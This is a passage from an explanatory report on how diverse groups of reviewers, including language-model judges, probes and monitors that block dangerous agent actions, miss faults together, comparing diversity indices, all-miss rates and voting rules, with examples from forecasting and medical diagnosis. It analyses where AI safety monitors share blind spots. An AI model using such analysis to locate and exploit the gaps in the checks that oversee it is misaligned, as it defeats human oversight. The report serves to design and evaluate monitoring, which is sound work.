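Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families barely reduced shared misses, although it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with the mass-mean probe, one of the two kinds of classifier they used. This probe compares a model's internal activity with its average activity for true and false claims. The other kind, the logistic probe, learns the weighting of that activity that best separates true claims from false ones.

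This is because the shared-miss formula adds a correlation term to the product of the miss rates, and changing the model family mainly affects the correlation term. The table gives both terms as percentages of false claims for the three families that had more than one model.

| Probe | Pair | Product of miss rates | Correlation term | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 4.9 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
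| Mass-mean | Different families | 5.1 | 3.8 | 8.9 |
| Logistic | Same family | 3.8 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Logistic | Different families | 4.1 | 4.3 | 8.4 |

About half of the shared misses would have occurred even if errors had been independent, because both models were often wrong. More accurate judges reduce both these misses and the additional ones due to correlated errors. If two judges each accept 21% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 10.4% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.7%. Lowering each judge's miss rate to 18% instead reduces it to 8.6%.

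The researchers saw the same effect when they compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers. After they adjusted the rate of yes answers to match the probes', pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims using their answers and 9.1% using mass-mean probes. Most of this drop came from the probes' greater accuracy. The product of the miss rates fell from 9.3 to 5.4 points, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0 to 3.7.

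This balance would shift for better judges. When miss rates are very low, the product of two judges' miss rates is negligible, and the rate at which both miss the same fault is roughly the miss rate times the correlation. Halving the correlation then removes about as many shared misses as halving the miss rate. Gorbett and colleagues' results apply to models that are wrong on about a fifth of claims, and are weaker evidence about judges that miss one fault in a thousand.

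Family averages also hide how much individual pairs differ: their shared-miss rates ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Someone choosing a second judge would learn more from testing a few candidates than from checking who made them.

### Finding shared errors through contradictions

Such a test usually requires claims with known answers, but the contradiction check described earlier doesn't, because it counts only cases where two judges both accept a claim and its opposite.

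Suppose two judges assess 100 pairs of opposite claims, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both judges also accept the true claim. The check finds these six, which proves a shared-miss rate of at least 6%. In the other four, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That judge's two verdicts are consistent with each other but wrong, and without the answers they look the same as correct ones.

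Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better minimum is possible without the correct answers or further assumptions. If two judges accept the same claim in a pair and reject the other, an observer sees the same verdicts whether both judges are right or both are wrong. The only guaranteed maximum is the rate at which the judges accept a common claim. That rate was usually above 70% for the models' own answers, so the maximum is almost useless to an operator.

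The check works best on judges that contradict themselves often. The models tended to answer yes, and contradictions revealed 71% to 98% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the range was 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it was 5% to 77%. Training a judge to be consistent can therefore make its shared errors harder to detect with the check without correcting them.

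The opposite claims also need to be written carefully. If both claims in a pair are true, two judges who accept both have made no mistake, and the count is no longer a guaranteed minimum.

The researchers also tried to find the errors that leave no contradiction. They took the claims that two logistic probes both accepted and ranked them by how unsure the less confident probe was. When a person reviewed the least certain tenth, 23% of those claims were false, compared with 10% of claims chosen at random. The second model added nothing to this ranking, and ranking by the more accurate probe's confidence alone worked better. Where answers were available for training, the best way to find shared errors was again to read a single model more accurately rather than to compare two.

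## What a diversity index measures

Testing every candidate group of reviewers takes time, so a safety team might prefer to compare groups by a single number. A composition index describes who the members are, for example by profession or model family, and requires only a list of members. An error index measures how often members fail on the same items, so calculating it requires a test with known answers.

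### Counting who the members are

A common index of composition bears the name of the sociologist Peter Blau. If pᵢ is the share of members in category i, then

Blau index = 1 − Σpᵢ²

In a council of five engineers, two lawyers and a physician, the professions' shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The squares of these shares add up to 0.47, and subtracting that from 1 gives an index of 0.53. The index is the probability that two names drawn at random from the list, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to people in different professions. It is 0 when everyone has the same profession. With three professions, its maximum is 0.67, when all three are equally common.

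The index does not depend on which professions the members have. Five lawyers, two physicians and an engineer score 0.53, the same as the original council, though they would probably find fewer flaws in source code. Replacing one of the original council's five engineers with a musician raises its score to 0.66. The score does depend on how finely someone divides the professions. If the list separates the five engineers into three software engineers and two security engineers, the original council's score rises to 0.72, although its members are the same.

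The bigger problem is that a list of members contains no information about their mistakes. Kohli's nine language-model judges came from seven families, which gives a Blau index of 0.84, the highest possible for those numbers, but on one of the tests they were worth only 2.18 independent votes. A composition index can show whether an organisation followed a recruitment rule, such as NIST's advice to involve several disciplines, but not whether the people it recruited miss different problems.

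### Counting how two reviewers fail

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 items whose correct verdicts are known.

| | Reviewer B right | Reviewer B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A right | 80 | 8 |
| Reviewer A wrong | 6 | 6 |

Researchers have turned these four numbers into many indices. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) is the classic comparison of ten, including disagreement, shared misses and error correlation. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, a recent audit by Donghwan Kim (2026), includes strict diversity and Jaccard overlap (he was not involved in the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues). The last column of the table gives the same indices for a less accurate pair. Both are right on 60 items and both are wrong on 15, while one alone is right on 15 and the other alone on 10.

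| Index | Calculation for A and B | A and B | Less accurate pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity (at least one is wrong) | (8 + 6 + 6)/100 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement (exactly one is wrong) | (8 + 6)/100 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Shared misses (both are wrong) | 6/100 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Jaccard overlap (both wrong, as a share of items with any mistake) | 6/20 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Error correlation | (80·6 − 8·6)/√(88·12·86·14) | 0.38 | 0.38 |

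A team that selected for the highest strict diversity or disagreement would get the less accurate pair, whose members are wrong about twice as often. Error correlation is the same for both pairs. The team would get the more accurate pair only by selecting on shared misses or Jaccard overlap.

Kuncheva and Whitaker recommended another index, Yule's Q, because it is easy to calculate and interpret. For A and B, Q is (80·6 − 8·6)/(80·6 + 8·6) = 0.82. For the less accurate pair it is 0.71, and since a lower Q means more diversity, that pair is the more diverse by this index too. Q and error correlation both run from −1 to 1, with 0 for independence, but their values for the same pair can differ widely. For A and B, Q is 0.82 and error correlation is 0.38. CAPA also accounts for whether two models choose the same wrong answer, which is irrelevant when a reviewer can only flag an item or pass it.

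Disagreement is closely related to the Blau index. With "right" and "wrong" as the categories instead of professions, Blau's formula gives 0.5 for an item that splits the two reviewers and 0 for any other item. The average over the 100 items is 0.07, half the disagreement. Kuncheva and Whitaker prove that the two measures are proportional in groups of any size.

### The classical comparison

Kuncheva and Whitaker wanted to know whether an index could predict how much a majority vote would improve on the group's best member. In their first experiment, they simulated groups of three, five or nine classifiers that were all about equally accurate, with every pair about equally dependent. All ten indices predicted the improvement well, with rank correlations of at least 0.94 in size. (A rank correlation compares two orderings, and is 1 when they are identical.)

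The indices predicted the majority's accuracy less well when some pairs of classifiers were more dependent than others. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on 18 of 30 items. Across these groups, nine of the ten indices correlated at only about 0.5 with the majority's accuracy. In one group, the members' errors were slightly negatively correlated, which should be better than independence, but the majority was right on only 17 items.

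The results were weaker still on real data. The researchers trained 14,700 groups of three classifiers to recognise breast cancer, giving each classifier in a group different measurements of the cells. No index had a correlation above 0.38 with the improvement from majority voting. The link between diversity and accuracy was again mostly weak in further tests on speech sounds and an artificial data set. In one test with neural networks, however, shared misses had a correlation of −0.95 with the majority's accuracy.

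Part of the explanation is that many indices give the same score when right and wrong answers are swapped. The majority of three reviewers is always right if two are always right and the third is always wrong, and always wrong if one is always right and the other two are always wrong. Disagreement is the same in both groups, and another of the ten indices gives both its maximum score. Shared misses do distinguish them, because only the second group has any. In 2002, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only shared misses and a measure of how unevenly difficult the items are correlated reasonably well with the results of majority voting. They were not surprised, because both measures are indirectly tied to accuracy.

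Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that there were sound reasons to want diverse classifiers, but that nobody had yet found a measure of diversity that helped to build better groups of them.

### Focal diversity

More recent work on language models often uses focal diversity, an index computed on one member's failures at a time. *Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity* (2023) traces the idea to defences against attackers who design inputs to fool a particular model. The defender wants to know whether the other models would still be right when that one fails.

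To calculate the index, researchers pick one member of a group of k and take only the items on which it fails. If F is the number of members that fail on an item, then

P₁ = average of F/k

P₂ = average of F(F−1)/(k(k−1))

score = 1 − P₂/P₁

On these items, P₁ is the chance that a member picked at random fails, and P₂ is the chance that two different members picked at random both fail. The researchers repeat this for every member and average the scores.

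Reviewer A in the example fails on 12 items, six alone and six with B. P₁ is therefore (6 × ½ + 6 × 1)/12 = 0.75, P₂ is 6/12 = 0.5, and the score is 0.33. B's score is 0.40, so the pair's focal diversity is 0.37. The less accurate pair scores 0.29. The index is calculated only from failures and depends on how many of them coincide, so a group doesn't score higher simply for failing often. One of Kuncheva and Whitaker's ten indices has the same formula but uses all items instead of one member's failures.

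Researchers use focal diversity mainly to choose a few models from a large pool. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a program that recalculates focal diversity from recent queries and changes the ensemble accordingly. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) applies it to models that answer questions about images.

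### Diversity scores that measure weakness

Donghwan Kim's audit tested whether five diversity indices measure anything about language models beyond the models' accuracy. The five were focal diversity and the four indices in the table other than error correlation. He formed every possible group of three models on each of three benchmarks and compared each group's majority vote with its best member.

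| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Groups of three | Majority beats best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 30 | 453 | 4,060 | 9.95% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 22 | 400 | 1,540 | 4.68% |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 20 | 578 | 1,140 | 0.61% |

The vote was less accurate than the best member by an average of 3.7, 2.7 and 7.1 percentage points. The other two members outvoted a correct answer from the best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one. In practice, a team may not know which member is best. When Kim used half of the questions to pick the best member and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won more often, but still in only 16.2%, 12.8% and 3.4% of groups.

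The audit leaves out questions for which at least one model's answer was missing. These were harder than the rest, so diversity might have mattered more on them. An earlier version of the TruthfulQA test always listed the correct answer first. Kim withdrew that version and collected new answers in November 2026, with the options in random order.

Strict diversity turned out to be almost the same thing as low accuracy. Its rank correlation with the members' average error rate was 0.991 on MMLU-Pro, 0.988 on TruthfulQA and 0.967 on MuSiQue. Much of this follows from an identity:

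strict diversity = 2 × average error rate − shared misses

Adding two reviewers' error counts double-counts the items both get wrong, so the shared errors are subtracted once. Reviewer A gets 12 items wrong and reviewer B gets 14, including 6 that both get wrong, so at least one of them is wrong on 12 + 14 − 6 = 20 items. A team that selects for strict diversity will therefore tend to select weak reviewers.

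Without an adjustment for accuracy, diversity even seems harmful. On MMLU-Pro, strict diversity correlated at −0.68 with the vote's advantage over the best member, while Jaccard overlap, a measure of similarity, correlated at 0.52. The next table gives the correlations after Kim held the best member's accuracy and the group's average accuracy fixed.

| Index | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
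| Strict diversity | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Shared misses | −0.40 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Jaccard overlap | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.16 |
| Focal diversity | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.34 |

On the two multiple-choice tests, the correlations now have the signs that advocates of diversity would expect. Shared misses have the strongest correlation on those tests, but their correlation on MuSiQue could be zero. The first three rows aren't independent evidence, because at a given average accuracy, one percentage point fewer shared misses always means two points more disagreement. When Kim held the accuracy of all three members fixed, the correlations for shared misses shrank to −0.28, −0.20 and −0.07.

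Kim also tried to predict the vote's advantage on new questions. The three members' accuracies explained between 51% and 65% of the variation. Adding any one of the five indices raised that share by less than 0.1 percentage points at best, and often lowered it slightly.

These results come from comparing existing groups that differ in many ways, so they don't show that diversity is useless. Chen ran a more direct test by matching the models' quality. He took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro and compared votes by groups of three different models with votes among three answers from the best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated answers.

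The mixed groups were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average and were ahead in all 60 random splits of the data. The splits reuse the same models and questions, however, so they don't show that other models would do as well. The advantage on mathematics problems was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. Without matching, the majority vote in groups of three on MMLU-Pro was on average ten points less accurate than the best member. A team that wants to benefit from diversity should therefore first find reviewers of similar quality, then choose those that fail on different items.

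### Why pairs do not determine the all-miss rate

Under the any-objection rule, a group's miss rate is its all-miss rate, β. Chen proves that in a group of three or more, the members' error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine β.

The earlier comparison of two three-judge panels involved correlated errors, but the same is true when no two reviewers' errors are correlated. Suppose three reviewers examine 100 faults. Each misses 20, and any two of them share four misses. Two independent reviewers would be expected to share four (20% of 20% is 4%), so every pair looks independent. The table shows two ways this can happen.

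| | With a common blind spot | Without a common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that nobody misses | 48 | 52 |
| Faults that one reviewer misses | 48 | 36 |
| Faults that two reviewers miss | 0 | 12 |
| Faults that all three miss | 4 | 0 |
| All-miss rate | 4% | 0% |
| Majority vote misses | 4% | 12% |

In the group with a common blind spot, all three reviewers miss the same four faults, and each misses another 16 that the others catch. The blind spot raises the correlation between their misses, and the lack of any other overlap lowers it by the same amount. If the three reviewers were fully independent, the all-miss rate would be 0.8%.

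Strict diversity, disagreement, shared misses, Jaccard overlap and error correlation are the same for both groups. Focal diversity differs (0.57 with the blind spot and 0.71 without it) because its formula counts how often three members fail together. It doesn't count joint failures of more than three members, so it can't determine the all-miss rate in groups of four or more either.

In Chen's mathematics test, for example, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems. To predict this figure from the correlations between pairs of models, Chen assumed that each model has a hidden score on each problem, that these scores follow a bell curve, and that a model fails when its score is too low. The prediction was 2.1% with one average correlation for all pairs and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair. The 95% confidence interval for β is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because every model failed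 on only 17 problems, but even its lower end is above both predictions.

The gap grew with the size of the group. The predicted and observed rates agreed for two models, but for all 67 the observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted one. Under the bell-curve assumption, β shrinks towards zero as models are added, but some problems remain that every model fails. Someone who judged panels by their average pairwise correlation would therefore be most overconfident about the largest ones.

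The predicted β also depends on which correlation is used in the formula. The average correlation was 0.78 between the hidden scores but 0.53 between the errors. Using 0.53 gives a predicted β of 0.16%, which makes the observed rate look 32 times too high instead of 2.5 times. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

The all-miss rate depends on the task as much as on the group. Of 63 difficult programming problems, five (7.9%, with an interval from 2.6% to 17.6%) were solved by none of the 18 models tested. Chen also gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. At least one model answered each question correctly when the questions were multiple-choice, but ten questions (12.7%) received no correct answer when the models had to write their own. Five language models graded the written answers by majority vote. The rate falls to 3.8% if one grader's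 approval is enough and rises to 24.1% if approval must be unanimous.

Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference between formats, because a model that doesn't know an answer can still pick the right option. Chen's multiple-choice analysis also included 52 models, compared with 18, which makes it more likely that at least one gets a question right. A reviewer looking for flaws in a program has no options to choose from, so all-miss rates from multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all reviewers would miss a flaw.

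### What tests of majority voting leave out

Most studies of diversity measure the accuracy of a majority vote, a measure that can favour the group that is worse at catching faults. In the example above, the group with a shared blind spot does better under majority vote but worse under the any-objection rule.

The reason lies in another identity from Kim's audit. For three reviewers, let D be the average rate of shared misses over the three pairs and F the all-miss rate. Then

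faults missed by majority vote = 3D − 2F

faults missed under the any-objection rule = F

Adding up the shared misses of the three pairs of reviewers counts a fault once if exactly two reviewers miss it and three times if all three do. Each of these faults is only one miss for the majority, so the majority's misses equal the total minus 2F, where F represents the faults that all three miss. At a given rate of pairwise shared misses, a majority vote therefore does better when more of those misses are shared by all three reviewers. It misses a fault that only one reviewer notices, because the other two outvote that reviewer. Under the any-objection rule, one objection is enough, so a third reviewer helps by catching faults that the other two miss.

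The any-objection rule also never misses more faults than the best member does. In all 6,740 groups in Kim's audit, at least one member was right on a question that the best member got wrong. If every question had been a fault and every wrong answer a miss, the any-objection rule would have beaten the best member in all of these groups. Majority vote beat the best member in 483 of them. On MMLU-Pro, the best of Chen's 15 models was wrong on 15% of the questions, but only 3% of the questions were answered wrongly by all 15.

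Such figures are an upper limit on what the rule can achieve. If 15 models guessed at random on questions with ten options, at least one would be right 79% of the time. Three reviewers who tossed coins would together flag 87.5% of faults, but also 87.5% of acceptable items. To measure the rule's value, researchers have to test it on acceptable items too.

*HALLMARK* (2026) did this for programs that check whether the references in a paper are genuine. The programs looked up each reference in three databases, and each database without a match counted as an objection. The last two columns show the results applied to 1,000 references, 50 of them faulty.

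| Rule | Faulty references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Faults caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any database objects | 83.5% | 72.9% | 42 | 693 |
| Most databases object | 41.7% | 20.1% | 21 | 191 |
| All databases object | 25.1% | 4.9% | 13 | 47 |

The majority rule caught only half of what the any-objection rule caught, so testing only majority voting would have greatly understated what the databases could detect together. But the any-objection rule also flagged almost three quarters of the genuine references, because each database covers only part of the literature. Most of these objections came from differences in which references the databases were missing.

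False alarms rose much less in *AgentTrust* (2026), which tested a system that blocks dangerous actions by AI agents. Fixed rules checked each action, and a language model then checked those the rules did not block. On an independent test, adding the model cut missed dangers from 6.4% to 0.3% and raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%. On the developers' own test, misses fell from 5.4% to 0.8% and false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. In a pilot on that test, using the model only when the rules produced a warning or an uncertain result kept about 80% of the improvement with about 30% of the additional false alarms.

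A majority vote can also overrule the only reviewer able to detect a problem. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combined fixed rules, a check for unusual behaviour and a language model to detect attacks among 1,000 messages, half of them harmless. The rules missed every attack of medium or high difficulty, so majority voting discarded most of the language model's correct detections.

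The any-objection rule kept these detections but also kept every member's false alarms. With Google's Gemma 4 as the language model, it added 27 false alarms to the 57 that the model raised alone. The researchers then let only the two most precise rules object on their own. This removed the 27 additional false alarms, but the result was identical to using Gemma 4 alone, which caught 419 of the 500 attacks. The rules therefore contributed nothing in that arrangement, even though they work very differently from a language model.

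Applying the any-objection rule to repeated verdicts from one judge helps only if the verdicts vary. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested this on records of AI agents at work. For one type of fault, flagging a record if any verdict flagged it raised the detection rate only to 36%, because the judge repeated most of its misses every time. If 5% of records contain a fault, this change also lowers the share of justified flags from 82% to 70%.

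### What a usable index would have to report

AI safety review seems to have no established diversity index. Gradient Institute recommends combining human review, rule-based checks and language-model judges with different training histories. It also recommends treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or novel cases as a possible warning sign, but it doesn't provide a numerical measure of diversity. A forum post, *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment*, proposes measuring how closely two models are related, for instance by how much of their training they share, which is also a measure of composition.

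The closest precedent comes from nuclear power. US regulations require plants to guard against common-cause failures, in which one error disables several redundant safety channels at once. In 2010, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a method for assessing whether a design is diverse enough, *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*. It groups designs by how much their technologies differ. The most different pairing is analog with digital, followed by two kinds of digital technology, such as ordinary processors and programmable chips, and then two makes of processor. The method also includes a tool for scoring a proposed design. Like the Blau index for a council, the score measures the system's composition, not how often its parts have failed together.

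*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) converts grades into an estimate of the share of failures that have a common cause. Engineers grade a system on its diversity, physical separation, testing, safety culture and other factors, and add up the points for each grade. For one system that shuts down a reactor, the method estimated that 4.5% of hardware failures and 42.9% of software failures would have a common cause. Nuclear engineers call this share beta, but it differs from Chen's β, which is a share of all test items.

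Nuclear engineers need such estimates because joint failures are too rare to count. AI developers can count them by planting hundreds of known faults and recording which reviewers find each one. An index based on such a test should state the task and the type of failure, because results for one task or type don't carry over to another. Chen's science questions show how much the format alone can matter, and the AI reviewers of astrophysics papers complemented each other much better on some kinds of error than on others. A single figure for all types of fault could hide one type that every reviewer misses.

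For each type, the index should give the all-miss rate and its confidence interval. If all three reviewers miss the same four of 100 planted faults, the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. If no fault gets past all three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a test of this size can't reliably distinguish the group with the common blind spot from the group without one. As a rule of thumb, if a group has no all-misses in n trials, its all-miss rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one fault in 1,000 gets past the whole group therefore requires about 3,000 planted faults with no all-misses.

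The index should also report each member's added catches, the faults that only that member finds. In the group without a common blind spot, each reviewer adds four catches, so removing any one would raise the all-miss rate from 0% to 4%. In the group with the blind spot, no reviewer adds any, and any two would catch as much as all three. Added catches can be used to decide whether a lawyer or another model family is worth the cost, while a Blau index or an average correlation cannot. They can mislead when two members duplicate each other. If only those two can find a certain kind of fault, neither has any added catches, but removing both would be a serious loss.

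Finally, the index must include false alarms, both for the group and for each member. Under the any-objection rule, adding a reviewer can never raise the all-miss rate, so if the index left out false alarms, a reviewer who objects to everything would look like the most diverse addition to any group. One judge in *trajectory-judge* came close to this, flagging 99% of the faulty records and 100% of the sound ones.

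## Forecasting and medical diagnosis by mixed groups

A reviewer who approves or flags an item chooses between two answers. Forecasters give numbers, such as a 70% chance that a bill will pass, and a group can average these instead of voting. Errors in opposite directions then cancel. If two people guess that a 100 kg crate weighs 80 kg and 120 kg, their average is exactly right. A vote can be right only if enough members are already right. It also ignores how sure they are, since someone who thinks an event is 51% likely casts the same vote as someone who thinks it is 99% likely.

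### The squared-error identity

In 1995, Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published an identity for ensembles of neural networks that holds for any group whose estimates are averaged. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

group's squared error = members' average squared error − spread of their estimates

The spread is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's average. If pᵢ is one member's estimate, p̄ the group's average and y the true value, each member's error has two parts:

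pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − p̄)² + 2(pᵢ − p̄)(p̄ − y) + (p̄ − y)²

Averaging over all members removes the middle term, because the members' deviations from the group's average add up to zero. The members' average squared error therefore equals the spread plus the group's squared error, which is the identity rearranged.

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an event at 30%, 60% and 90%, and the event happens, so that y = 1.

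| Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average of the column | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The group's forecast is 60%, with a squared error of 0.16, which is the members' average squared error of 0.22 minus the spread of 0.06. Since the spread is never negative, a group can't do worse than its members do on average. It can do much worse than its best member, whose squared error here is 0.01.

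Because spread is subtracted from the members' average error, more spread lowers the group's error only if the average error rises by less than the spread does. Changing a forecast usually changes both. If the three forecasts were 50%, 60% and 70%, the spread would be only a ninth as large, but the group's squared error would still be 0.16 because the members would be more accurate on average. If someone who says 0% replaces the forecaster who said 60%, the spread rises from 0.06 to 0.14, but the members' average error rises from 0.22 to 0.50, so the group's error rises from 0.16 to 0.36.

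Unlike the error indices in the previous section, the spread has a formula that does not include y, so a team can calculate it before the outcome is known. The team then knows how much better the group will do than its average member, but not how good the average member is.

### Why the third-best model added the most

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) examines which models a forecasting system should consult if it is limited to five forecasts per question. The researchers, from the London company Mantic, used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. One was whether the chat company Discord would announce a stock market listing before July 2025 (it did not).

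The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on other forecasting questions. For each question, a program collected information available at the time of the forecast, and each model then made three forecasts. The researchers scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. A team's forecast was the average of its five, limited to between 5% and 95%.

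The score for one question is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right outcome would score 100. A forecast of 80% scores 68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't.

The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. To see how much each model mattered, the researchers looked for the best team without it. The best team without Grok 4 did about 1.7 points worse, even though Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out the specially trained model made the result about 0.6 points worse. Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 made it less than 0.1 points worse, since either could largely replace the other.

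Grok 4's forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models, while its accuracy was within a few points of theirs. Such a difference can matter more than slightly better accuracy, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a forecaster has an average squared error of 0.16, and nobody's errors lean in one direction. Averaging their forecasts with those of an equally accurate partner, whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with theirs, lowers the squared error to 0.152. A partner with a squared error of 0.17 and a correlation of 0.6 lowers it to 0.132. This second partner would remain the better choice until their own squared error exceeded about 0.22, close to the 0.25 that anyone can achieve by always answering 50%.

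The result for Grok 4 is less certain than the explanation. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the best team on the same 113 questions, and gave no confidence intervals. They consider the ranking of the models' contributions robust and the sizes rough, but a single question could account for Grok 4's lead. Suppose four forecasts put the chance of an event at 5%, Grok 4 put it at 80%, and the event happened. The team's average forecast would be 20%, compared with 5% if another 5% forecast replaced Grok 4's. Grok 4 would improve the team's score by 200 points on that question, and by 1.8 points on average across all 113.

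### Forecasting errors that models share with people

Averaging forecasts can improve accuracy even when the forecasters make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts, so lower is better. Claude scored 0.161, Gemini 0.182 and GPT-4o 0.183. These scores, the correlations and each model's average bias imply that the average of the three forecasts would score about 0.150, which is 15% lower than the models' average score and slightly better than Claude alone.

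Metaculus's human community scored 0.084 on the same questions. People had the advantage of being able to follow the news, while the models received only the question and some background. But the models answered in 2025, when some of the outcomes were probably in their training data. All three models were both right and extremely confident on 27% of the questions, but excluding those questions left the correlation between their errors practically unchanged, at 0.78.

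All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Theodor Spiro, who conducted the study, tested whether this kind of error had spread to people who consult language models. Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast from February 2023 onwards.

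The community's forecasts had moved slightly towards what the models would later predict, with a correlation of 0.20. But they had also moved towards the truth, as forecasts should when news comes in, and the models' predictions pointed towards the truth as well. A regression separated the two influences:

shift = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

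If the models' forecast was 20 points above the community's earlier one, the last term adds about half a point to the shift. The 95% confidence interval for that addition runs from about −0.5 to +1.5 points, so the models' forecast may have had no influence.

This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the site publishes a median, which hardly moves if a few of them copy a chatbot. The second forecast came only a few months after the launch, when few people had much experience with such models.

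Spiro's last test suggests that the models may instead have learned biases from what people wrote. Before ChatGPT's launch, people and models overestimated the chance of events on much the same topics (a correlation of 0.87 across five topics), and both overestimated by 25 points on technology questions. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, but there were only 60 later questions, and a change of this size could easily be due to chance. If the models did learn human biases, adding a person to a group of models would correct fewer errors than the differences between people and models suggest.

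### Physicians and language models on 2,133 cases

The largest test of groups that contain both people and language models comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on written descriptions of patients, which typically list symptoms, history and test results. The researchers collected 40,762 responses from 3,669 physicians, more than half of whom were still in training. They gave the same cases to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, and asked each model to rank its five most probable diagnoses.

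Physicians and models answered in their own words, so a program matched each diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary. A diagnosis then received 1 point for each list in which it came first, ½ for second place, ⅓ for third and so on. The program multiplied the points from each list by a weight for the physician or model that gave it, added them up and ranked the diagnoses by their totals.

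Suppose a physician and two models, weighted equally, each rank a different diagnosis first and pneumonia second. Pneumonia gets half a point from each, for a total of 1½, while each first choice gets 1 point, so the group ranks pneumonia first although no member did. As with averaging, the group can give a better answer than any of its members.

The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases, which they excluded from scoring. Each correct answer raised a member's weight, and raised it more if other members had got the case wrong. All physicians shared one weight because many had solved only a few cases. Groups also generally beat individuals when all members had equal weights.

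The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was among the top five. The figures for models come from a preprint of the study, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (2024).

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct diagnosis among the top five |
|---|---|
| Weakest model (Llama 2) | 45% |
| Average physician | 51% |
| Best model (Claude 3 Opus) | 65% |
| All five models combined | 72% |
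| Five physicians combined | 78% |

A physician paired with any of the models did better than either alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The accuracy of a group's first choice was harder to improve. All five models combined ranked the correct diagnosis first in 48% of cases, compared with 49% for Claude 3 Opus alone.

The researchers formed these groups only in their calculations. Nobody saw anyone else's answer, and no patient was treated. The platform's editors may also have preferred interesting cases to very ordinary ones, which would help explain why physicians were wrong so often. Zöller and colleagues therefore expect the improvement in real practice to be smaller.

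### How physicians and models err differently

Zöller and colleagues also counted how often humans listed the correct diagnosis when a model had left it out, and how often models listed it when humans had left it out. The ranges cover the five models.

| Who missed the diagnosis | Share of cases missed | Second opinion | Share of those misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
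| A model | 34–54% | Five physicians | 55–65% |
| One physician | 49% | A model | 31–51% |
| Five physicians | 22% | A model | 17–32% |

The average physician was less accurate than four of the five models but still caught almost a third of the best model's misses. The figures imply that the best model and an individual physician both missed about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their misses had been unrelated. Their errors therefore had a correlation of roughly 0.3. The correct diagnosis was on at least one of their lists in only about 76% of cases, which limits what the pair can achieve.

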